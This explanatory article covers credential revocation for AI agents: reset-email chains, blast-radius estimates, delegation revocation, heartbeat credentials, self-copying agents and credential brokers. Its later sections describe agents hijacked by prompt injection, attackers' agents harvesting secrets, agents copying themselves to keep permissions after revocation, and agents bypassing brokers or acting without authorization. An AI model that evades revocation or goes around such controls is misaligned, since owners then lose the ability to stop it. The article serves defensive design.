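Anyone who can read a mailbox that receives password-reset messages can use them to get into other accounts. Li, Wang and Sun call the registered email account a single point of failure for a person's other accounts in *Email as a Master Key*. Wang, Arora and Reiter report in *The 2FA Illusion* that 89.1% of the 239 busy websites Li and others examined in 2018 let users reset a password with email alone.

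A second login step, such as a code from a phone, doesn't always prevent this. Wang, Arora and Reiter also cite an experiment in which Amft and others simulated being locked out of 71 accounts at websites that offer such a step, and recovered 52.1% of the accounts using only the registered mailbox.

*Lost and Found*, a 2025 Black Hat talk, defines a recovery method as an independent communication channel agreed between the service and the user. It distinguishes attackers who control that channel, and can try to take over the account, from those who only know what the channel is, and can only try to send spam or lock the owner out. A spammer who has Anna's alias is in the second group, but a thief with the assistant's mail credential can read mail sent to that address, so a read-only mail credential is enough for a reset.

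Separate aliases for each service don't solve this problem, because they all forward to the same mailbox. If the assistant reads that mailbox, its mail credential gives access to every service's reset messages.

A password reset can also give an attacker more power than the assistant had. The assistant's payments credential might only let it view invoices, but an attacker who resets the account's password can sign in as the owner and do whatever the owner can. Carefully dividing the assistant's permissions doesn't limit what an attacker can do after a reset.

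Other credentials can create new ones. Help Net Security's *Attackers abuse OAuth apps to initiate large-scale cryptomining and spam campaigns* describes attackers who used a compromised company account to register a new application with its own secrets and to add secrets to applications the company already used. Microsoft's analysts noted that attackers can keep access through such applications even after losing the original account. A spammer, however, can't use Anna's alias to get a second one, because creating aliases requires access to her account.

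### A graph of what leads to what

To work out what to revoke, the owner can draw the credentials as a graph, with an arrow from one to another whenever the first can read, create or reset the second. Let R(c) be the set of credential c and every credential reachable from c through any number of arrows. If c leaks, the owner has to treat all of R(c) as compromised.

Suppose the firm registered the office mailbox as the reset address for documents, chat, code hosting, customer records and payments. The calendar and cloud-hosting accounts send their reset messages to an administrator instead. The mail credential then has five arrows, and a leak of that one credential compromises six of the eight services. If a document also contains the cloud-hosting key, there is a two-step path from mail to documents to cloud hosting, and the total rises to seven:

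| Arrows in the graph | Services compromised if mail leaks | If documents leaks | If calendar leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mail can reset five accounts | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Mail can reset five accounts, and a document contains the cloud-hosting key | 7 | 2 | 1 |

A service-side leak therefore lets the attacker reach everything in R(c), not just the scope of one credential. For mail, that is nearly as much as a thief would get from the whole store.

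Real breaches can spread in a similar way. In May, Microsoft (2026) described an attack that began with a single compromised identity. The attackers then took data from the victim's Microsoft 365 applications, file-hosting services and production systems in the cloud.

Hammann, Crabb and colleagues found in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* that the connections between accounts are specific to each person's setup, so generic security advice does little to fix the problems they cause. Two firms using the same eight services could have quite different connections among their accounts if they had registered different reset addresses.

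*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) uses the more detailed "account access graph", which joins the ways into an account with "and" or "or". Unlike simple arrows, this can represent an account that requires two things at once. The account's security score comes from the stronger method when an attacker needs both, such as a password and a phone code, and from the weaker when either is enough, such as a password or an email reset. An account with excellent login protection and a weak reset therefore gets a low score.

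Because of the "and" connections, the owner also has to consider stolen credentials together. If a cloud-hosting reset requires one code sent by mail and another sent by chat, neither the mail credential nor the chat credential alone leads to cloud hosting, but a thief with both can get in.

The owner has to start by revoking the credentials that give access to others. If the owner changes the payments password while the thief can still read the mailbox, the thief can reset it again. The owner should therefore revoke the mail credential, wait until the mail service refuses it, and then secure the five accounts. If credentials form a loop, with each giving access to the next, no starting point is safe, and the owner may have to suspend all of them at the same time.

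Replacing all six credentials might interrupt work unnecessarily if the thief never used the mailbox to reset anything. The owner can reduce the disruption by checking each account's history, which normally records resets. An account with a complete history and no reset since the leak may need no further action. But reading a key in a document leaves no trace at the service that accepts the key, so the owner has to replace the key unless the documents service has a reliable record of who opened the file.

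### Estimating the blast radius

Security researchers call the extent of the harm from one compromise its blast radius. The graph gives the worst case, but some arrows are harder for an attacker to follow than others. Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, estimate the average blast radius by giving each step a probability. They designed the method for ransomware (malicious software that locks files and demands payment) spreading between computers in a company network, not for an agent's credentials.

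In their simplest example, the network has a web server, an application server and a database. They allow the attacker up to two steps, and treat the first as certain if a connection exists. From the web server, the attacker can reach the application server, and from there has a 30% chance of reaching the database. The probabilities for each starting point are:

| Starting point | Web server | Application server | Database | Expected number compromised |
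|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Application server | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Database | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The average is (2.3 + 3 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2.1 computers out of three, so the blast-radius estimate is 70%.

The same calculation for the eight services, where mail can reset five of the other accounts, gives six compromised services if the leak starts at mail and one if it starts at any of the other seven. The average is 13 ÷ 8, or about 1.6 of the eight services (20%), compared with 12.5% if no service gave access to another. That increase is modest, even though a leak of the mail credential compromises 75% of the services. An owner deciding what to revoke therefore needs the figure for the credential that leaked rather than the average.

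Treating the first step as certain also fits this example poorly, because some resets fail. If each reset had the 52.1% chance of success that Amft and others measured, a thief starting from mail would compromise 1 + 5 × 0.521 = 3.6 services on average. In another of their examples, Tyagi and Murugesan multiply the probabilities of both steps and get about 2%, but their own formula, which treats the first step as certain, gives 20%.

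The method also assumes that different paths succeed or fail independently, which Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge may not hold when an attacker uses a single stolen credential. If the five resets were independent, the thief would succeed at all five only about 4% of the time. If they all succeeded or failed together, as they might if the same phone protected all five accounts, the chance of losing all five would be 52%. The average number of services lost is 3.6 in both cases, but sharing a phone makes losing nearly everything much more likely.

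Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, come closer to the agent's situation, because their arrows represent credentials that lead to other credentials. They multiply the probability that each credential is compromised by the total importance of everything it leads to, then add up the results. If all eight services are equally important and each credential has a 1% chance of compromise in a month, the expected loss is:

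**0.01 × 6 + 7 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.13 services a month**

Without the resets, the expected loss would be 0.08. With them, it would rise to 0.37 if the mail credential's risk were 5%, perhaps because strangers can write to the mailbox. Mail alone would account for 0.30 of that. The formula slightly overstates the loss because it counts a service twice if two separate compromises reach it. The result supports the principle that a credential with a high risk of compromise should give direct or indirect access to as little as possible.

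Taipale and Lainio looked for the best way to divide a company's systems into separately protected groups without slowing them down too much. In a test based on recorded traffic, dividing the systems reduced the expected harm by up to 36% compared with a single group. The risks were invented, and the method can't estimate them for a real firm. The main version of the method also allows only one way to obtain each credential, so it doesn't fit a cloud-hosting key that a thief could get either from a document or through a reset.

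### Application secrets and AI agents

The attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets in late 2026 gained access in several quick steps. According to Microsoft, once their agents had an application's secret, they could use whatever permissions an organization had given that application, and they went on to act inside those organizations.

Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, adds that Microsoft's researchers saw the sign-ins begin on October 28, all from one internet address. The leaked secrets were still valid. In one case, the attackers took credentials and data from storage accounts and from Azure Key Vaults, where organizations keep keys and passwords. They also misused the victim's AI services.

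Revoking the application's secret stops new sign-ins with that secret, but any key the attackers copied from the vault keeps working until its owner replaces it. The attackers could have used the secret to reach every key the application had permission to read, so the defender can leave a key in place only if the vault's records show that nobody read it. The defender would also need to search separately for any jobs the attackers left queued.

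Microsoft's November 25 follow-up, *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), names six groups that had abused the framework, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet. It says they used ARTEX to speed up their existing methods. Separate credentials can still limit such attacks, but the owner has less time to revoke the first credential before an agent finds the next one.

### Removing arrows before a breach

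A firm can reduce the number of credentials it would have to revoke after a breach by limiting in advance which credentials can lead to others. The simplest step is to remove an agent's right to create credentials. The office assistant doesn't need that right to manage appointments and send contracts, so the firm can reserve it for an administrator's account that no agent uses. This also makes delays in revocation less harmful, because a thief can't use a credential's last few seconds to create a replacement, as was possible with the deleted AWS key. However, some cloud-hosting work does require new credentials, and an agent that passes permissions to sub-agents raises the same difficulty.

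Keeping secrets out of readable data removes another way for a breach to spread. The firm can search its documents, chats and code for keys and replace any it finds, since deleting the text would not disable copies. Automatic masking can hide secrets in logs, but only those the software recognizes. Microsoft (2023) expanded masking in its own build logs (records of automated software builds) but cautioned that the patterns used to detect secrets were not comprehensive.

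Secrets that an agent's host needs should also be kept out of the agent's reach. In the Claude Code case, Microsoft advised treating a workflow as high-risk if it reads untrusted GitHub content and has access to secrets, file-reading tools or a way to communicate externally. In February, Microsoft (2026) similarly warned that credentials and data accessible to the self-hosted agent OpenClaw can leak if the owner doesn't add safeguards.

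The firm can remove the five reset arrows from mail by registering a separate recovery mailbox for those accounts and giving no agent access to it. A leak of the assistant's mail credential then compromises one service instead of six. The recovery mailbox becomes the firm's most valuable account, but it receives little ordinary mail and no assistant can expose its contents.

The recovery mailbox also needs its own recovery method. *Web password recovery* (2018) explains that email providers commonly ask for an alternative address for this purpose. If the firm gives the office mailbox as the alternative, a thief who controls the office mailbox could use it to reset the recovery mailbox, and then reset the five accounts. Forwarding recovery messages to the office mailbox would leave the accounts just as exposed.

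Removing too many recovery routes can lock out the owner. In *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs*, Radomirović notes that some connections between accounts have allowed takeovers, but also that people have lost access to crucial accounts and cryptocurrency wallets because connections were missing. The firm therefore needs at least one way back into the recovery mailbox that doesn't pass through an agent, such as printed recovery codes in a safe, if the provider offers them.

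After a breach, the owner still has to look for credentials that weren't in the graph when the attack began. The owner has to ask each affected service for everything created since the earliest possible time of the compromise, including keys, applications and sharing links, and for any changes to reset addresses. Starting from when the owner noticed the breach would be too late. A list of new applications would also miss a secret that an attacker had added to an old one, so the owner has to check the creation dates of both applications and their secrets. The owner should remove anything that nobody at the firm can account for, along with anything it could have created.

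## Sub-agents and delegated permissions

Agents also pass access on deliberately, which is called delegation. Suppose the office assistant needs a contract translated. It can start a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of its work, and give it permission to read the contract in the documents service. If the owner later revokes the assistant's documents credential, the sub-agent may keep its access, depending on how the assistant delegated it.

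### Three ways to pass on a permission

The simplest way to delegate access is for the assistant to give the translator a copy of its own credential. The translator then gets every permission the assistant has at that service, and the owner can't revoke one agent's access without revoking the other's.

The assistant can instead exchange its token for a narrower one. Under RFC 8693, an OAuth standard from 2020, the host sends the assistant's token to the authorization server and requests a new token for the translator, perhaps one that only permits reading. The standard doesn't link the two tokens after the exchange, so whether revoking the assistant's token also revokes the translator's depends on the authorization server. If the translator's token remains valid, the translator can keep using it until it expires. A July 2026 draft standard, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, builds on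 RFC 8693 and adds cascading revocation, which ends a permission along with everything derived from it.

The assistant could also use a macaroon, a token to which any holder can add restrictions but from which no holder can remove them. Google researchers introduced the design in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can work back to the key. The documents service starts with a secret key k:

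- s₀ = HMAC(k, the token's identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "contract 17 only")

The service gives the assistant s₀. The assistant calculates s₂ and passes it to the translator with the two restrictions. The translator could add a third restriction by using s₂ as the next key, but it would need s₁ or s₀ to remove either of the original two. The service knows k, so it can repeat the whole calculation and check that the final code matches.

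Every narrower version still contains the original identifier. If the service stops accepting that identifier, the assistant's macaroon and all the versions made from it stop working. To stop only the translator, the assistant has to prepare in advance, for example by adding a restriction that requires a fresh proof from another server. Even then, a proof the server already issued works until it expires, according to Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026).

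| Method | Effect of revoking the original | Can the owner stop only the sub-agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | Stops both agents | No |
| Exchanged token | Stops the sub-agent only if the server links the two tokens | Yes, if the server can revoke the new token |
| Macaroon | Stops both agents | Only if a restriction allows for it |

### Withdrawn grants in databases

Database designers also had to decide what happens to the permissions a user has passed on when that user's own permission is withdrawn. In System R, an IBM research database, the creator of a table could let other users read or change it, and could also let them pass that permission on. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) holds that withdrawing a grant should leave permissions as they would be if the grant had never been made. If the creator gave a permission to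 X, and X gave it to Y, withdrawing X's permission also removes Y's, because X would have had nothing to give, unless Y also has the permission from an independent source.

An independent source has to lead back to the creator. Otherwise X and Y could grant each other the permission and keep it after the creator had withdrawn it. Griffiths and Wade prevented this with timestamps. An onward grant survives only if the user who made it had already received the permission from a source that still remains. Suppose that at time 20 B gives X permission to delete rows, at time 25 X passes it on to Y, and at time 30 C separately gives X the same permission. If B then withdraws its grant, X keeps the permission through C, but Y loses it because C's grant came after X's grant to Y.

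In 1978 Ronald Fagin showed that this scheme could take away permissions that users should have kept. When someone made the same grant twice, System R recorded only the earlier time. In the example, X might repeat the grant to Y at time 40, after receiving the permission from C. System R would ignore the repeat, so when B revoked its grant, Y would lose access despite the valid second grant. Fagin's version recorded every grant, and he proved that it worked correctly.

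Sometimes a grantor wants withdrawing a permission to end any grants the recipient has made from it, even if the recipient also holds the same permission from someone else. Griffiths and Wade allowed for this with labels. If A labels a grant to X, and X uses the same label when passing the permission on to Y, then A's withdrawal removes Y's permission even if B has given X the same permission without the label.

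Cascading revocation can also remove too much access. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of an employee who gets promoted. When the company withdraws the employee's old permissions, everyone the employee had authorized loses access as well. The paper proposes a revocation that doesn't cascade, and an explicit denial that blocks a user's permissions without deleting them. An agent's owner could use such a denial to suspend an agent during an investigation, then lift it without rebuilding everything the agent had delegated.

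Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, sorted the possibilities by three yes-or-no questions, which gives eight types of revocation:

- Does it also affect the people to whom the recipient passed the permission?
- Does it override permissions that the recipient has from others?
- Does it stop others from granting the permission again?

Cramer and Casini found in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* that some of these types of revocation give different results depending on timing. Suppose A has given a permission to both B and C, then revokes B's using a type that cascades and overrides other grants. If B happened to pass the permission to C just beforehand, C loses it, even though A also granted it to C directly. If B was about to pass it on but hadn't yet, C keeps it.

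They also point out that the right type of revocation depends on the reason for it. It makes sense to keep the permissions an employee granted to others when the employee changes jobs, but to delete them when the employee has abused trust.

### Who should lose access when one delegation ends

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, apply the independent-source idea to AI agents. They draw delegations as a graph G, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it delegates to. The arrows start from a root, such as the firm's owner. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from the root. When someone withdraws delegation e, these agents should lose access:

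**T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})**

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that have a path from the root, and the backslash means "except". The formula gives the agents that had a path before the withdrawal but have none afterwards.

Suppose A is the office assistant, B is another of the firm's assistants, C is a translator that works for both, and D is a proofreader that C uses. The owner has authorized A and B to read contracts, and they have both passed this on to C:

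| Delegation withdrawn | Agents that should lose access |
|---|---|
| A to C | None |
| B to C | None |
| C to D | D |
| A to C and B to C, together | C and D |

Suppose agents A and B each give agent C permission to read contracts for translation, and C passes that permission on to agent D. When A withdraws its delegation, C and D can still read contracts for B. A simpler system might revoke C and everything downstream of it. That revokes too much, because B's translations stop even though nobody withdrew B's permission.

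Under-revocation can occur when the agents belong to different organizations. Suppose only A has delegated to C, and D belongs to an outside proofreading company. If A withdraws its delegation, both C and D should lose access. But if the firm revokes access only for the agents in its own records, C will lose access but D will keep it.

When an owner withdraws several delegations at once, the system must calculate their combined effect. Withdrawing either A's or B's delegation alone removes nobody, so a system that calculates the two results separately and then combines them will wrongly leave C and D with access. Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each, withdrawing two to four of an agent's incoming delegations at a time, in 39,991 combinations. In 21.25% of these, combining the separate results missed at least one agent that should have lost access. The graphs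 were artificial, so the percentage is weak evidence about real firms, but an owner responding to a breach is especially likely to withdraw several delegations at once.

The calculation also has to treat each permission separately. If A lets C read contracts and B only lets it read the calendar, C should lose access to the contracts when A withdraws its permission.

### Testing the rule on agent workflows

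Liu and colleagues then ran agent workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of several agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, producing 500 traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had permission from more than one other agent, like C. In eight, agents from different organizations shared an agent. The researchers repeated the runs to check that the software behaved consistently, so the sample for judging how common sharing is remains 25. They also designed the workflows themselves.

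They replayed 1,960 withdrawals on these traces and compared the simpler methods with the formula. Revoking everything downstream matched the formula's result in 35.7% of cases. Revoking only within one organization matched in 49.0%, and missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where an agent in another organization should have lost access. In 320 selected cases, a shared agent still had permission from another source. The formula preserved that agent's access in all 320, while revoking everything downstream removed it in all of them.

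The formula's perfect score is unsurprising, since the formula also defined the right answer. The simpler methods' failure rates are more informative, though they depend on how the researchers built the workflows. As a check, the researchers extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications written by others. In 31 of these graphs, at least one step could follow from more than one other step. The graphs show the order in which a program runs its steps, which doesn't always match who authorized whom.

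Each organization needs evidence about delegations it didn't make to use the formula across organizations. VERA has the delegating organization sign each delegation and the receiving organization sign a list of those it has accepted. Without that list, someone could hide B's delegation to make C appear to have lost all its permissions. The software rejected all 260 attempts to do this in the LangGraph tests. For a graph of 2,000 agents, calculating who should lose access took about two milliseconds, and checking the evidence took less than half a second. But VERA doesn't deliver the revocations to the services, and it can't resolve a dispute if an organization signs contradictory records.

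### When the shared agent is compromised

Now suppose a malicious contract hijacks C while C is translating for A. The owner withdraws A's delegation because the attack arrived through A's task. Under the formula, C remains active because of B, just as it would after a routine withdrawal, so the attacker can use B's permission to keep reading contracts.

The owner should instead withdraw every delegation to C in a single calculation. C then loses all access, and so does D unless it has permission from someone else. Liu and colleagues similarly note that revoking everything an agent holds suits a stolen key but is too broad for ending one working relationship. Even D's separate permission may be unsafe if C has sent D text, because that text could have hijacked D as well.

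The three kinds of breach therefore call for different responses:

| What happened | What to withdraw | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| A no longer needs C | A's delegation to C | Keeps B's permission |
| A service leaked the credential C holds from A | That credential | Keeps B's permission if it has a separate credential for it |
| An attacker stole C's stored credentials | Every delegation to C | Stops until the owner issues replacements |
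| An attacker hijacked C | Every delegation to C | Stops until the owner has cleaned or replaced it |
| An attacker hijacked A | Every delegation to A, and anything A may have created | Keeps B's permission only if A's messages can't have hijacked C |

To keep working after a leak, sub-agent C needs separate credentials for its work for A and for B. The firm therefore has to issue one credential per delegation, rather than one per agent and service as proposed, and so has more credentials to manage.

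Zhu and Wang point out that even withdrawing every delegation can miss a job that C has already handed to a program outside its descendants.

### Why a list of current access isn't enough

To use the formula, the firm has to know who delegated to whom, not just which agents have access. Suppose that in one firm the owner authorized agent A, and A authorized agent C. In a second firm, the owner also authorized C directly. Both firms have the same access list, but if each owner withdraws A's permission, C should lose access only in the first.

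*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of such hidden differences grows very quickly with the number of agents. The proof starts with a chain in which the owner authorizes agent 1, agent 1 authorizes agent 2, and so on. It then adds shortcuts, such as a direct delegation from agent 1 to agent 5. A shortcut doesn't change who has access or who can reach whom, because the chain already connects the two agents. But each shortcut can determine whether an agent keeps its permission after some later revocation. With N agents there are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, so at least 2^(N(N − 1)/2) arrangements look the same but can require different decisions later. For eight agents, that is 2²⁸, or about 268 million. Recording which arrangement is the real one takes only 28 bits, but there is a risk that someone will discard the record as redundant.

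The researchers also tested whether language models could make these decisions. They wrote pairs of cases with the same current access and the same later revocation but opposite correct answers. With the full history, GPT-5.6 got both answers right in 30 of 32 pairs. With a short summary of events, it got both right in none, because the summaries in each pair were identical and the model had no way to tell the cases apart.

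In a second test, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 read events in batches and updated their own notes, which had enough room for a complete record. Qwen3.6 answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 4 answered 61. With an exact record instead of their own notes, they answered 94 and 88 correctly. An agent's own memory is therefore a poor place to keep track of delegations. In another experiment, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions under each of two arrangements. All eight went through when its decision was final, but none did when separate software checked each action against a trusted record.

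### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

Deochake proposes a system in which a parent agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat, and its sub-agents must include a recent one whenever they use their credentials. If the parent stops signing heartbeats, its sub-agents soon lose access, and so do any sub-agents of their own. The owner doesn't have to find and notify each one. A service can check a heartbeat with a stored public key and its own clock, so revocation works even if the service can't reach the issuer.

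The longest a sub-agent can continue after its parent stops is:

**maximum age of a heartbeat + interval between heartbeats + clock error**

With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10 seconds, the limit is 40 seconds plus any clock error. A one-hour access token that nobody revokes could work for the full hour, 90 times as long.

In a test with five worker agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Deochake shut down the agent coordinating them. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the workers made another 175 tool calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued until the tokens expired. With heartbeats, they still made 48 calls in about 12 seconds before stopping. Shutting down the coordinator didn't revoke the OAuth tokens, so the test compares heartbeats with waiting for expiry. Revoking the tokens promptly could have stopped the workers much sooner. In a larger test with 49 agents on four levels,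 all 48 agents below the root lost access within 16 seconds of its shutdown.

Heartbeats also work when a sub-agent doesn't cooperate. Deochake told one sub-agent to ignore authentication errors and keep going, but the service refused all ten of its calls.

The method is much weaker if the parent is compromised. A hijacked parent keeps producing heartbeats until someone notices and stops it. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce them indefinitely, so the owner has to tell every service to reject that key. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware so that a thief can't copy it.

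A parent can also try to cut off one sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. But in this design, all of a parent's sub-agents use the same heartbeat, so the excluded sub-agent could continue if another passed the heartbeat on. This is a particular risk if the agents forward heartbeats to one another, which is one of the delivery methods Deochake suggests.

Lost heartbeats can cause over-revocation, although this was rare in a simulation. When 10% of heartbeats were lost, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. A shared agent like C needs a separate credential from each parent. If C's only credential depends on A's heartbeats, C will stop when A stops, even if B still needs it.

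### Agents that copy or replace themselves

Delegation is harder to track when an agent can edit its own code, start copies of itself or return to an earlier version. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how permissions can then multiply or outlast a revocation. If an agent with a spending limit of 100 units makes two copies, each may inherit the full limit, so together they can spend 200. If one copy keeps access to private data and the other keeps a way to send data out, they may be able to combine these in a way nobody approved.

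If a copy of an agent is offline when the owner revokes the original, it can return with a stored permission that still appears valid. If an agent crashes while replacing itself with a new version, both versions may keep running. Restoring an earlier version can bring back permissions that the owner has since withdrawn, because the restored code matches what the owner once approved.

Zhu and Wang's solution is a ledger outside the agents' control that checks every protected action. Each version gets a new identity, even if its code is identical to an older one. The identity includes a list of all its ancestors:

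**ancestors(copy) = ancestors(parent) ∪ {copy}**

To revoke a version and its descendants, the owner adds that version to a list of revoked ancestors. The ledger rejects any agent whose own ancestor list contains a revoked version. The owner doesn't have to find every copy, because even a copy that has been offline for a month will fail at its next protected action.

When an agent divides into copies, the ledger blocks the original and splits its remaining budget among the copies. If the original has spent 30 of its 100 units, two copies might get 40 and 30, but not 70 each. Restoring an old version of the agent creates a new ledger entry and doesn't refund anything already spent.

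Each copy has exactly one parent, so unlike C, it has no alternate path. If the owner revokes an ancestor, even a harmless copy loses access until an independent authority approves it again. This is stricter than VERA's rule but makes sense after a hijack, because a copy may have inherited the attacker's instructions along with its parent's memory.

The evidence so far comes from a small prototype. It made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, each run in two versions of the software, and preserved the rules through 16 simulated crashes. It was also connected to two public systems for self-modifying agents, using one descendant or code change from each. The prototype doesn't verify who is sending a request, which a real system would have to do. The guarantees hold only if every protected action passes through the ledger. If an agent copies itself to another computer along with an ordinary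 API key, the service will accept the key without consulting the ledger.

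## Brokers that keep credentials out of the agent's reach

An agent that holds an API key can call the service directly, bypassing any ledger or delegation rule the owner has set up. A broker prevents this by keeping the key and making each call for the agent. The agent gets only a connection to the broker, which the owner can cut without changing the key.

### Forwarders in early operating systems

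Operating-system researchers worked out this idea in the 1970s. In a capability system, a program can use a file or another program only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that names the thing and permits its use. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, pointed out that these permissions are hard to withdraw because a program that receives a capability can copy it and pass the copies to other programs.

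Redell considered several remedies. A could search B's memory and delete the copies, but B might be moving them during the search or have already sent them elsewhere. The object's owner could change its identifier, but that would disable every capability for it, including those of programs that should keep access. Or A could give B permission only to call a caretaker, a small program that uses its own capability for the object to do what B asks. To stop B, A would take that capability away from the caretaker.

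A caretaker that served several programs would have to tell them apart and apply different rules to each, which would duplicate the system's own protection. Redell instead used one caretaker per recipient, the same principle as one alias per contact. Redell also described a more efficient version that uses stored links instead of programs. Anyone who passes access on adds a link to the chain, and the last recipient has only the permissions that every link allows. Each distributor can cut their own link, which ends access for everyone further along that chain.

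Many computer scientists nevertheless believed that capability systems couldn't revoke access. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) answered them in *Capability Myths Demolished* with a version of Redell's design. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol that she can later withdraw. She creates a pair of linked objects: F, which accepts Bob's messages, and R, which passes them on to Carol. She gives Bob F and keeps R. Bob can share his access with Ted only by giving him F. When Alice disables R, the F that Bob and Ted hold stops working, so both lose access to Carol, even if Alice has never heard of Ted.

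Forwarders also suit the translator C, which works for both A and B. If A and B each give C a separate forwarder, A can revoke its own and C can keep working for B. Nobody has to calculate which agents still have a valid path, because each path is a separate chain of forwarders. The proofreader D also keeps access if C passed both forwarders on to it.

Miller and Shapiro note in a footnote to *Paradigm Regained* that the simple caretaker works only if Carol, the object behind it, doesn't give clients direct access to itself. A cloud-hosting service might give such access. If the assistant requests a new API key through a forwarder, the service's reply contains the key, and the assistant can then bypass the forwarder. A broker therefore has to block requests that create credentials or remove the credentials from the replies.

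### A request through a broker

Suppose the office assistant has to move another meeting, this time through a broker:

1. The model chooses a connection, such as "office calendar", and writes the change to make. It has a list of connection names but no calendar token.
2. The host sends the request to the broker, with proof of which assistant is asking.
3. The broker checks whether its rules allow this assistant to make this change through this connection.
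4. If they do, the broker attaches the calendar credential and sends the request to the calendar service. It won't attach that credential to a request for any other address.
5. The broker records the request and returns the service's reply to the assistant.

An attacker who hijacks the assistant can't make it reveal the calendar token, because the assistant doesn't have it. If the attacker makes the assistant send a request to the attacker's own server, the request arrives without the token.

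Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, a draft specification, calls this arrangement a proxy and compares it with two alternatives:

| Arrangement | What the agent holds | What a thief gets from the agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | No credential for the service | No credential for the service | Every call has to pass through the broker |
| Short-lived token | A narrow token that lasts seconds or minutes | Access until the token expires | The service must be able to issue such tokens |
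| Scheduled revocation | The real, long-lived credential | Access until the broker revokes it | If the revocation fails, the credential stays valid |

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens where services support them, because the agent can then call the service directly. But a service may keep accepting these tokens, like any others, for a while after they are revoked. A broker that acts as a proxy can stop the agent's new requests sooner, because only the broker needs to be updated. Neither arrangement cancels a transfer that the payments service has already scheduled.

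The proposal requires the agent to explain why it needs access. The broker stores the explanation for later investigations but must ignore it when deciding whether to grant access, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing one. The broker sends riskier requests to a person and refuses them if nobody answers within five minutes, unless the owner has set a different limit. It occasionally presents a harmless request as suspicious to check whether approvers are still paying attention.

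A broker doesn't help if the agent can go around it. A hijacked agent might find a key in another program's settings file and call the service directly. Hartman recommends blocking direct network connections between the agent and the services behind the broker, instead of relying on the agent to use the broker. Blocking these connections doesn't work with short-lived tokens, since the agent needs a direct connection to use them.

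CB4A is one person's draft, which the IETF, the internet standards body, has not endorsed, and it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. In Sweeney's July draft on delegation (2026), agents likewise receive tokens for particular operations, while the underlying OAuth tokens stay hidden from them.

### Eight credentials behind 24 connections

With a broker, the firm can revoke one assistant's access to one service without issuing each assistant a separate credential. The broker can hold one calendar credential and give each of the three assistants its own connection. If the owner cuts the office assistant's connection, the other two keep working. Eight credentials can therefore serve all 24 connections, which helps when a service issues only one key per account.

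Sharing a credential this way has two drawbacks. The credential has to permit everything any of the three assistants needs, so only the broker's rules keep each assistant within its own limits. The calendar service's log also attributes every request to the broker, so an investigator needs the broker's log as well. Miller and Shapiro describe a similar problem for a security officer who needs to know who can reach a compromised object. A list of everyone with direct permission would include the forwarder but omit Bob, who reaches the object through it.

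A broker also changes how the owner responds to a leak from the service itself. If the company that hosts the customer records leaks the credential, cutting the assistants' connections doesn't stop the attacker, who can go straight to the service. The owner has to revoke the credential there and store a replacement in the broker. All three assistants lose access until the replacement is in place, whereas with separate credentials only one would. But nobody has to update the assistants' settings.

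### Testing a commercial broker

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could find or misdirect a credential held by a broker. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the broker they tested. In September 2026, they ran a program in the product's isolated environment with one connection at a time, first to FRED, a public database of economic statistics, and then to GitHub.

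The program searched for credentials in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and a GitHub request it had prepared itself, and found none. It then called GitHub through the broker, and GitHub recognized the account even though the program had supplied no credential. The credential did not appear in responses from three websites that send back whatever they receive, and OpenAI's service rejected a request because the request contained no credential. The successful GitHub call is an important control because a program with no network access would not have leaked anything either.

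All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connection didn't work because the broker put the key in a request header and FRED expects it in the web address. The researchers scored security separately from whether connections worked, so this failure didn't lower the score. Nothing leaked, but an owner who made the same mistake while replacing a revoked key would interrupt legitimate work.

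Sixteen probes of one product can show that its basic separation worked on the day of the test. The researchers didn't test redirects to other addresses or a permitted service that had been compromised. They also didn't measure how long replacing a credential takes, which an owner would need to know after a leak.

They also rated eight threats with and without the broker. Each score is their own estimate of likelihood multiplied by their estimate of impact, both on a scale from 1 to 5:

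| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| The agent sends a credential to the wrong address | 20 | 4 |
| A program finds a credential on the agent's machine | 20 | 4 |
| A connection has too much power | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages reveal a secret | 16 | 8 |
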